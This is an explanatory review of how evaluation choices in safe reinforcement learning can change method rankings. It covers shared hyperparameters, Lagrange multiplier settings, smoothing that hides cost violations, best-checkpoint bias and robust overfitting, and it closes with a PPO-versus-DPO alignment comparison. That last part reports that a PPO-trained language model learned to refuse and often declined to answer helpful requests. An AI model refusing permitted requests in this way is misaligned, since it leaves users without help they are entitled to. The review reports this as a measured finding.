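CRAX contains an accidental test of how repeatable its results are. Tomilin and colleagues ran the default settings for 500 million steps in their main evaluation, then again as the baseline for a hyperparameter search. The table compares rewards on the easiest version of Reacher Reach.

| Method | Main evaluation, ten seeds | Hyperparameter search, three seeds |
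|---|---|---|
| PPO-Sauté | 176.6 | 24.8 |
| FOCOPS | 149.4 | 120.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100.2 | 56.8 |
| P3O | 98.6 | 31.4 |
| PPO-PID | 89.4 | 67.9 |

On this task, PPO-Sauté came first in the main results, its only win there, and last in the search. A few failed runs could lower a three-seed average, but all five methods scored lower in the search, so something besides the seeds may also have differed.

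In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with PPO-Lagrangian and added a reward bonus from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. They counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the limit. In dense traffic, the bonus reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% over ten seeds.

They then compared two independently trained sets of runs with the same configuration. Catastrophe rates differed by 7.5 percentage points in light traffic, 6.8 in medium and 8.2 in dense. Four seeds appeared in both dense-traffic sets, and on those the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the 12.2-point improvement from the bonus. The simulator can redraw the traffic independently of the scenario seed, which may partly explain why runs with the same seed differed. The 95% interval for the bonus's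 improvement is 3.2 to 21.8 points, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that its direction is detectable but its size is imprecise.

### One clip setting reorders the methods

CRAX takes its shared hyperparameters from Brax, an earlier simulator whose developers tuned them for walking robots without a safety limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested these settings on the easiest versions of three tasks, changing one at a time and using three seeds and 300 million steps. One of the settings was PPO's clip setting ε, which is 0.3 by default and which FOCOPS does not use. Each cell in the table gives the reward, followed by the cost.

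| Method | ε | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.3 | 33.9 / 23.8 | 25.3 / 24.6 | 38.0 / 25.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 37.2 / 24.9 | 81.2 / 24.9 | 108.7 / 24.3 |
| PPO-PID | 0.3 | 34.0 / 23.9 | 31.4 / 25.2 | 48.8 / 25.4 |
| PPO-PID | 0.1 | 37.3 / 25.0 | 81.4 / 25.1 | 94.6 / 24.1 |
| P3O | 0.3 | 34.3 / 24.7 | 34.0 / 25.3 | 28.9 / 32.2 |
| P3O | 0.1 | 37.4 / 25.3 | 82.1 / 25.9 | 116.4 / 22.1 |
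| FOCOPS | none | 36.8 / 24.8 | 50.3 / 24.2 | 112.9 / 24.3 |

FOCOPS beats the other three methods on every task when ε is 0.3, but on none when ε is 0.1. The new leads on Point Goal and Reacher Reach are too small to trust with three seeds, but the one on Point Push is about 31 points. That lead is unlikely to be luck, because all three clipped methods improved and an ε of 0.2 also gave high rewards, between 67 and 75.

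The table of wins uses ε = 0.3 throughout. Three of FOCOPS's six wins are on Point Push, one at each level. PPO-Lagrangian would probably have won at the easiest level with a lower ε, but the search did not cover the harder levels. A poor value of ε worsens the results of only the methods that use it, so giving every method the same value does not guarantee a fair comparison.

Tuning also improved FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues ran a second search, with 500 million steps, over the settings specific to each safety method. Lowering the weight with which FOCOPS penalizes large policy changes raised its reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2. A faster multiplier raised its reward on Reacher Reach to 131.0, higher than any of the other three methods reached there. These searches don't show which method is best once all are well tuned. They also stopped at ε = 0.1, and an even lower value might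 do better.

A shared hyperparameter value can't always suit every method. For example, any entropy coefficient used for all four methods favors some of them. This coefficient sets the size of the bonus for keeping actions random. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the rewards of the three clipped methods on Point Push to between 70 and 75, but reduced FOCOPS's reward from 50.3 to 29.3.

For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS, these general settings affected reward more than the safety settings did. Changing a safety setting altered the reward by a factor of 2.5 at most. The largest change came from P3O's initial penalty weight on Reacher Reach, where values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave rewards of 66.5, 31.4 and 76.5. Even that change may be noise, because if the effect were real, the reward would more likely rise or fall steadily with the weight, or peak at the middle value. A research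 group that tunes only the safety settings could therefore miss most of the available reward.

Costs were much steadier. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit in all but one configuration. Even so, a small difference in cost can decide which method wins. With ε at 0.1, P3O and PPO-PID had slightly higher rewards than PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push, but PPO-Lagrangian would win because only its cost was below the limit of 25. PPO-Sauté was less steady, and changing the discount on its cost allowance from 0.99 to 0.95 produced costs between 84 and 102.

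The best general settings also vary between tasks. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a Lagrangian version of SAC as a baseline, with a policy learning rate of 0.0003 for speed-limit tasks and 0.000005 for goal-reaching tasks. With the higher rate, the baseline's reward on PointGoal1 fell to about zero. A researcher who used that rate for every task would have a weak baseline on PointGoal1.

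### Sensitivity to the multiplier's settings

According to the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used safe RL library, a high initial value or learning rate for the Lagrange multiplier can lead to low reward, while a low value for either can lead to violations of the limit.

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on four navigation tasks with the multiplier fixed at many values, using ten seeds. The value at which the cost met the limit of 25 differed between tasks, and reward dropped at higher values. The usual automatic update matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the agent pursuing reward first and correcting its behavior later, as the penalty grows.

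PPO-PID tries to reduce the swings of the usual update. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, proposed setting the multiplier to

ν = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · D)

where e is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, I is the running total of e, and D is the increase in cost since the last update. K_P, K_I and K_D are settings called gains. Stooke and colleagues reported better performance and less dependence on hyperparameters than with the usual update.

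Spoor and colleagues got mixed results with PPO-PID. It violated the limit less often on two tasks. On Push1, for example, it did so in 2% of the later training steps instead of 21%. On Button1 it had slightly more violations and less reward, and on Goal1 it never got down to the limit. They tried only one set of gains, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. With these gains, if the cost is 60 and the limit is 25, the running-total term grows by 0.0035 per update and needs nearly 300 updates to reach 1. Such a slow response could explain the failure on Goal1, so that failure is weak evidence against PPO-PID in general.

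CRAX reports less sensitivity to the multiplier's learning rate. When Tomilin and colleagues raised it from 3 to 30, PPO-Lagrangian's cost hardly changed on Point Goal and Point Push, though it rose from 24.0 to 28.3 on Reacher Reach. However, they tried no values below the default of 3, and OmniSafe links low values to violations. Their runs also lasted 500 million steps, which gives the multiplier a long time to settle.

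The strongest claims that the older updates are sensitive to their settings come from papers that propose a replacement. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) says the older updates need retuning for each environment, and Belouadah and colleagues report that their own method depends less on the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. The claims may be right, but these researchers had more reason than most to look for settings where the older updates fail.

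Tetteh and Fleming show how such settings can affect a comparison within a single library, OmniSafe. On a simulated racetrack, agents trained with their CLIP bonus had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. A PPO-Lagrangian baseline with closely matched settings had a rate of 2.5%. Another, which differed in its initial multiplier, number of training passes per update and seeds, had a rate of 18.3%. The bonus therefore looks harmful compared with the first baseline and helpful compared with the second. Because the baselines had only two and three seeds, and no agent completed the first stage of the track, they draw no conclusion about safety from either comparison.

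The cost limit can also act as a hyperparameter. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that any limit above zero confuses the problem definition with a hyperparameter and makes training brittle. PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX is a partial counterexample, because it adapted to limits of 15, 25 and 35 on all the tasks tested. Lowering the limit by ten reduced its reward much more than raising the limit by ten increased it.

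### Where a shared codebase can mislead

A shared codebase can still put one method at a disadvantage on every task of a certain kind. In CRAX, FOCOPS does well at navigation but barely learns to walk. On the easiest speed-limited task for a two-legged robot, it earned only 9% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. Belouadah and colleagues ran both methods in OmniSafe and found nearly the opposite. FOCOPS earned 83% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward on a similar walking task, with both methods slightly over the limit, but on the navigation task PointGoal it earned less than PPO-Lagrangian and had a cost of 31.

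Each study used the same codebase for all its methods, so neither result comes from mixing libraries. The studies differed in their tasks, training lengths and default settings. Tomilin and colleagues' hyperparameter searches included no walking task, so a setting or programming error that stops FOCOPS from walking could have gone unnoticed. Either would have inflated P3O's lead, most of which comes from walking tasks. CRAX has no version of CPO, so its results can't show whether CPO is less safe than Lagrangian methods.

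Results from a fast simulator may also not hold in a slower one. Tomilin and colleagues checked this by training PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, in both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. In both, the reward ended near 3,000 and the cost hovered around 25. Reaching those levels took about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, and the robot exceeded the limit by less in CRAX along the way. The two simulators handle contact between objects differently, and the PPO programs differ too. The check covers one method on one task, so it doesn't show whether rankings carry over. The navigation tasks in CRAX are deliberately harder than the originals, so their scores are not comparable.

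The length of training may matter even more. For the four-legged robot, each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so 500 million steps take more than nine months of continuous movement. Few people could train a physical robot for that long, and a different method may be best after a short period of training. P3O learned faster than both PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on five of the eight easiest tasks, and the ranking by learning speed differed from the ranking by final reward.

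## Smoothing, averaging windows and the choice of checkpoint

A training run produces a long series of rewards and costs, which researchers reduce to a curve and a few numbers. They may average the series, or score only the final or best policy. These choices can change how two methods rank even when both are implemented, tuned and seeded the same way.

### How smoothing hides a violation

Reinforcement learning programs often work in epochs, rounds in which the agent plays some episodes and the program updates the policy. Let x_t be the average cost per episode in epoch t. A moving average with a window of w epochs replaces x_t by

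m_t = (x_t + x_(t−1) + … + x_(t−w+1))/w

An exponential moving average mixes each new value with the previous average:

e_t = αx_t + (1 − α)e_(t−1)

Here α is the weight of the new value. With α = 0.05, a cost has a weight of 5% when it is new and about 1.8% after 20 more epochs.

Suppose a robot's cost is 15 in every epoch except one, when it jumps to 200, and the limit is 25. A 20-epoch moving average peaks at (19 × 15 + 200)/20 = 24.25. An exponential average with α = 0.05 also peaks at 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 15 = 24.25. Both curves stay below the limit, although the robot incurred eight times the permitted cost in one epoch. A 10-epoch moving average of the same run would peak at 33.5, above the limit.

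| Moving-average window | Highest cost shown | Epochs shown above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw data) | 200 | 1 |
| 5 | 52 | 5 |
| 10 | 33.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 24.25 | 0 |
| 50 | 18.7 | 0 |

A short averaging window makes a violation look milder but longer, and a long one removes it. Counting violations from a smoothed curve may therefore give a number that is too high or too low.

Violations disappear because an average lets safe epochs pay for unsafe ones. If the cost alternates between 10 and 40, every moving average over an even number of epochs is exactly 25, though the agent breaks the limit half the time. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, discuss this problem under the name of error cancellation. For a cost limit d, their two ways of adding up violations amount to

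weak: Σ(x_t − d)  strong: Σ max(0, x_t − d)

Over 100 epochs of the alternating example, the weak sum is 0 and the strong sum is 750. Müller and colleagues note that driving very carefully in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the previous one. In their simulations, the strong sum grew more and more slowly with an algorithm they designed to damp these swings, but not with the standard versions. Earlier theoretical guarantees for this family of Lagrangian methods bounded only the weak sum, so a method could satisfy them while still swinging between safe and unsafe policies.

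Raw curves can also mislead, because if each point comes from only a few episodes, some peaks reflect unlucky episodes rather than a worse policy. Smoothing removes those peaks along with real violations, but testing each policy on more episodes helps tell them apart.

### Error bands that are too narrow

Smoothing reduces fluctuations within a run but not the differences between seeds. Suppose runs settle at different reward levels, with a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, and each run fluctuates around its own level with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single reading from a randomly chosen run then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1. Averaging 20 readings whose fluctuations are independent lowers this to √(5² + 5²/20) = 5.1, and even a much longer window cannot lower it below 5.

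A worse mistake is to treat the 20 readings as 20 separate experiments. If any two readings from the same run have correlation ρ, the resulting error band is too narrow by a factor of

√(1 + (w − 1)ρ)

In this example ρ is 0.5, so the factor is 3.2. With three seeds, a researcher who made this mistake would report a standard error of 0.9 points instead of 3.0. If the readings within each run were almost identical, the factor would approach √20, about 4.5. A bootstrap that resamples individual readings instead of whole runs has the same fault.

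Smoothing also understates how much individual policies vary. In the example, the standard deviation is 5.1 for the smoothed runs and 7.1 for the policies saved in the last epoch.

### Unequal windows and logging intervals

A moving average of past values lags behind a rising curve. If reward rises by b points per epoch, a w-epoch average trails it by b(w − 1)/2, and an exponential average eventually trails it by b(1 − α)/α. Of the two averages that gave the same peak of 24.25, the moving average therefore lags by 9.5 epochs and the exponential one by 19.

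Suppose a new method and a baseline each gain 0.4 points per epoch and end at 20 and 18 points. If the researchers smooth the new method's scores by averaging the last 20 epochs and the baseline's by averaging the last five, the curves end at 16.2 and 17.2, so the baseline appears to be ahead.

Averaging costs over equal windows can also produce a wrong ranking. A method with a steady cost of 24.5 never exceeds the limit of 25, but with a 20-epoch window its curve is higher at every point than that of the robot whose cost jumped to 200, so the robot looks safer.

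Differences in logging frequency can unintentionally make averaging windows cover different numbers of epochs. If one program records the cost every epoch and another every tenth epoch, a 20-point window covers 20 epochs of the first run and 200 of the second. The second program also has a 90% chance of missing a violation that lasts one epoch.

### What safe RL papers measure

Some safe RL papers smooth their results. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) smooths its training curves to make them easier to read, but also tests each final policy separately on 50 episodes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) plots the cost per episode as a window average. Neither paper shows that smoothing changed a ranking. Smoothing can hide violations as a matter of arithmetic, but it is unknown how often it has done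 so in published comparisons.

Differences between final cost and cost during training are easier to document. Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation for CRAX as

1/(d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

where C(t) is the cost after t steps and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. A value of 0.5 means that the excess cost, averaged over training, was half the limit. On the easiest speed-limited task for a two-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all ended within the limit but had exceeded it earlier, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS never exceeded it, but it barely learned to walk. PPO-PID overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did, which is what Stooke and colleagues designed it to do. A table of final costs would hide most of that benefit, and so could a heavily smoothed curve.

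*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* uses three other measures over all training episodes: the average cost, the share of episodes that break the cost limit (violation rate) and the average excess in those episodes (violation magnitude). These measures can rank runs differently. The table compares two invented runs of 100 episodes with a limit of 25.

| Measure | One episode at 200, the rest at 15 | Every episode at 26 |
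|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 15 | 26 |
| Average cost | 16.85 | 26 |
| Violation rate | 1% | 100% |
| Violation magnitude | 175 | 1 |
| Cumulative violation | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The run with the spike looks better on the first three measures and worse on the last two. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets a stricter standard, under which learning is safe only if every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the limit. Both runs fail this standard if their costs reflect the policies rather than luck.

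Final cost matters most when a robot trains in a simulator, while cumulative cost matters most when it learns among people. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) reports both the policy's cost as training proceeds and the total cost over all of training.

### Final, last-window and best-checkpoint scores

Researchers commonly score a run by its last checkpoint, the average of its last few, or its best one. The last checkpoint shows what someone gets by running the program to the end, but if the method is unstable, the score can depend on exactly when training stops. Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces this effect, though the result may not describe any single policy.

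Reporting each method's best checkpoint favors unstable methods because larger swings produce higher peaks. Suppose one method's checkpoints average 20 points with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 18 with a standard deviation of 3. If ten checkpoints vary independently, the expected best score is 21.5 for the stable method and 22.6 for the unstable one. Neighboring checkpoints usually have similar scores, which makes the effect smaller. Saving more checkpoints also raises the expected best score.

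Whether such a lead is real depends on what causes the swings. If they come from testing each checkpoint on too few episodes, the score of the unstable method's chosen checkpoint will fall back to about 18 in a fresh test. If the policy itself gets better and worse during training, the chosen checkpoint is better than the others, and a user who saved it can deploy it.

For this reason some researchers defend choosing the best checkpoint. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each. To find out how good each policy in a run really was, they tested it from 500 starting positions. They then measured how far the current policy had fallen from the best one so far:

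degradation = (best − current)/(best − min(current, average so far))

If the best policy scored 18, the current one scores 14 and the average so far is 10, degradation is (18 − 14)/(18 − 10) = 0.5. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a moon-landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d, which simulates a two-legged robot, so the last policy was often well below the peak.

Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the last policy with policies chosen by two other rules. The first rule chose a policy by running fresh test episodes. Its choice beat the last policy in 66% of comparisons when degradation was below 0.25, 95% when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and 100% when it was higher. Each test used only five episodes, and testing added about 20% to the resources needed for training. The second rule chose the policy with the highest average over the latest 50 training episodes, and its results were much closer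 to those of the last policy. Those 50 episodes may come from several successive policies, so this rule has the same weakness as a smoothed curve. The researchers had picked the numbers of episodes that worked best on these same tasks, so the results may overstate how well both rules work.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can change with the codebase without anyone noticing. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that Stable Baselines3 returns the last policy by default, while Sample Factory and RL Games choose one based on its training episodes. A comparison of libraries at their default settings may therefore also compare checkpoint rules.

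Their study covers only reward, and a cost limit makes selection riskier. A policy with a true cost of 26 has a 37% chance of passing a limit of 25 when the standard error is 3. With ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is 99%, so a researcher who picks the highest reward among those that pass will almost always select an unsafe policy. As with tuning, testing the selected checkpoint again on fresh episodes removes the bias.

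### A scoring rule that accounted for a lead on Atari

In a 2021 paper, Agarwal and colleagues found that the scoring rule was enough to explain a published improvement on Atari 100k. The developers of CURL, an algorithm that learns from screen images, had tested each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to their own runs of DER, an older algorithm, DER scored higher than CURL's published result.

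The paper on another algorithm, SUNRISE, reported the best result from eight settings for each game. If the eight settings are equally good, the maximization bias is about 1.4 standard deviations. Averaging over 26 games does not cancel it, because the bias raises the score on every game.

### Early stopping in adversarial training

The best-known example of a checkpoint effect in a safety method comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training protects a network by training it on such images:

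minimize over θ: Σ max over δ: loss(x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is an image with label y, and δ is a change to its pixels within a fixed bound. The standard version finds δ by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the loss and moves δ back inside the bound whenever a step leaves it. Robust error is the share of test images the network gets wrong under attack.

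In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images) and lowered the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, training a released model further raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

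Newer methods had reported large gains over PGD training. The leading one, TRADES, had a published robust error of 43.4%, eight points lower than PGD training run to the end. When Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of PGD training, with the same network and attack as in the TRADES paper, its error was 42.3%. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, close to the 51.4% for PGD training. The two methods were about equal under the same checkpoint rule. These figures come from slightly different versions of the attack, so a gap of one point means little. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements.

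They had chosen the best checkpoint by its error on the test images, which can make a result look too good. To check this, they chose a checkpoint for a smaller network using 1,000 held-out training images. That checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on them. Selection bias was small here because the error followed a clear trend rather than fluctuating randomly.

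The checkpoint rule also changed the ranking of techniques for preventing overfitting on the smaller network. The final error is an average over the last five epochs, except in the bottom row, where it is the error of the checkpoint chosen with the 1,000 images.

| Technique | Final robust error | Best robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights (weight decay) | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
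| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Extra images labeled by another network | 47.1% | 40.2% |
| Early stopping | 46.9% | 46.7% |

Weight decay has a lower error than cutout at the best checkpoint, but its final error is 6.4 points higher. Training with the extra images is no better than early stopping by final error, but 6.5 points better at the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the final and best-checkpoint columns to the error swinging widely from epoch to epoch. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is only about half a percentage point, so the best checkpoint probably was more robust than the typical one. Rice and colleagues accept the improvement as real, provided that training stops at the right moment.

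### Weight decay reverses the ranking again

PGD training and TRADES differed in more than early stopping. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed the settings used by 21 adversarial training methods. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, the batch size from 32 to 256 and the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005. Only two of the 21 methods stopped training early. One was TRADES, whose released code ended training one epoch after the learning rate fell.

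Pang and colleagues then retrained both methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network, choosing the best checkpoint each time. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks.

| Weight decay | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

TRADES leads by 2.2 points at the lower weight decay and by 1.6 at the higher one. However, its original code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training. With each method at its own weight decay, PGD training leads by 1.3 points, or by 0.7 if TRADES also keeps its original way of normalizing data when generating attacks. Rice and colleagues probably found a tie because giving both methods early stopping removed an unfair advantage for TRADES, while the unequal weight decay hid a smaller, real one. The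 size of that real advantage is uncertain because Pang and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread across seeds.

Lower weight decay made overfitting begin sooner, so a fixed stopping epoch could favor one setting over another. Pang and colleagues checked for this by lowering the learning rate before overfitting began, and a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave the most robust network.

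### Robust overfitting in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are six years old, but robust overfitting remains a problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it more severe when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range than by up to 2/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tests a newer rule for updating network weights. In some runs, the best checkpoint was strong but the last was much weaker, and the paper recommends using robustness on separate validation images to decide when to stop training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) already uses this procedure to compare methods.

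Stability is itself a claimed advantage of some newer methods. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports BETA's results at both the best and last checkpoints. BETA is about level with older methods at the best checkpoint and clearly ahead at the last, a difference that reporting only one checkpoint would have hidden. It therefore adds little robustness for someone who can set aside validation images and stop early, but may add a lot for someone who must train for a fixed time.

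Results can change sharply within a single epoch, and a moving average can hide the change. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies a form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack to reduce computation. In one run, accuracy under a stronger attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch, while the network continued to resist the one-step attack used in training. If accuracy had been steady at 45% until then, a 20-epoch moving average would still have been 42.8% after the drop.

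## PPO and DPO for aligning language models

Developers often train language models on preference pairs to make them helpful and teach them to decline dangerous requests. They can use the pairs to build a reward model and then run PPO, or train on the pairs themselves with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO matched or beat PPO in the 2023 paper that introduced it, but PPO came out ahead in two 2024 studies. The methods differ in their objectives, code and data. PPO trains on answers that the current model has just written, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set.

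### The PPO pipeline

Both methods start from a model already fine-tuned on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of this model is the reference model, π_ref.

For PPO, developers next train a reward model r on the preference pairs. They assume that people who see prompt x prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

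where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a reward gap of 2 raises the better answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

PPO then trains the language model, π_θ, to

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ, π_ref)

The model writes an answer y to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and the KL term penalizes drift from the reference model. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward strange answers that the reward model scores too highly. PPO's clipping can't replace the penalty, because it limits each update but not the total drift.

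In practice, each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. The program gives each token a penalty equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the reference, and adds the reward model's score at the last token. If β is 0.05 and the current model makes a token twice as likely as the reference does, the penalty is about 0.035. PPO also trains its usual value network, so the program typically handles four networks: the language model, the reference, the reward model and the value network.

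PPO leaves many implementation choices open. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 21 settings for its PPO runs, not counting those of the reward model. It also compares eight details of its code with those of five other open-source programs. Only one of these details, rescaling the advantages, is the same in all six.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective. For any reward function r, the policy that maximizes it is

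π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference gives two answers 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1, the best policy gives them 73% and 27%. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. The preference formula, however, uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model π_θ in place of π\* leaves a loss that the program can minimize directly:

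L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have the most influence on each update.

DPO needs no reward model, no value network and no text generation during training. Rafailov and colleagues give defaults for β, the batch size, the optimizer, the learning rate and its warmup period. Users must also choose the reference model and the number of passes through the data.

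The two objectives have the same solution only if the reward of every answer can be inferred from the preference pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three possible answers. The reference policy assigns 50% probability to each of the first two answers and none to the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss depends only on those two answers and is lowest whenever the second has zero probability. A policy that gives the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore minimizes the loss, although nothing in the data supports the third answer. PPO's penalty for diverging from the reference rules this policy out. The example shows only which policies minimize DPO's loss. Training starts at the reference and may never reach such a policy.

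### Early results in favor of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues ran three comparisons. In the first, they trained GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. They tried four values of β for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. DPO achieved higher reward at every level of KL divergence from the original model, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. They had also worked to strengthen the PPO baseline by normalizing its rewards and tuning it further.

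In the second, a model with 6 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4, as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. GPT-4's choices between the two methods varied with its instructions, favoring DPO 47% of the time when it was asked for the better summary and 54% when it was also told to value conciseness.

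The third comparison, on dialogue, had no proper PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model that others had trained, but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat the base model. So they generated 128 answers per prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and used this as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better. That is a good result for DPO, but it doesn't show how a well-trained PPO model would have done.

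They report almost no tuning for DPO and give no spread across training seeds for either method.

### Three changes to PPO

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and Code Llama 34B on programming problems. They started with a PPO implementation that used batches of 64 and added three changes in turn. First, they normalized the advantages by subtracting the batch average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. Next, they increased the batch size, to 512 by default, which makes each update less noisy. Finally, they updated the reference model's weights as a moving average of the trained model's weights, so that the KL penalty no longer keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

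The dialogue scores below come from a reward model that was not used in training. The programming scores are the share of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that a model solved within five attempts. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates new answers with the current model, labels them and trains on the resulting pairs.

| Method | Dialogue | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
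| DPO | 0.611 | not tested |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On dialogue, PPO was 0.095 ahead of DPO before the three changes, which together added only 0.012. On programming, the changes took PPO from 16 points behind iterative DPO to 10 points ahead, and most of the gain came from advantage normalization.

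Xu and colleagues tuned PPO and DPO unequally. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but kept its learning rate at one value. For PPO, they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, and they describe no such selection for DPO. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, the SFT model solved 15.2%, but the DPO model solved none and much of its output was meaningless. A low enough learning rate would have kept the DPO model close to its starting model, so the settings were wrong for the task, and the score of zero is little evidence of what DPO can achieve there.

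The paper doesn't report the number of seeds. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

### A safety comparison that depends on the data

Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for both helpfulness and safety. They tried removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, then also removing pairs in which both were safe. Each cell gives helpfulness relative to a published model, followed by the share of safe answers.

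| Preference pairs | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 / 99.5% | −1.62 / 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 5.88 / 92.6% | 2.46 / 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | −8.04 / 94.9% | −2.86 / 95.8% |

PPO is safer and more helpful than DPO in the first two rows, but DPO is better on both measures in the third. The reward model learns what counts as helpful from pairs in which both answers are safe. Without these pairs, PPO learned that refusing was always acceptable and often declined to answer.

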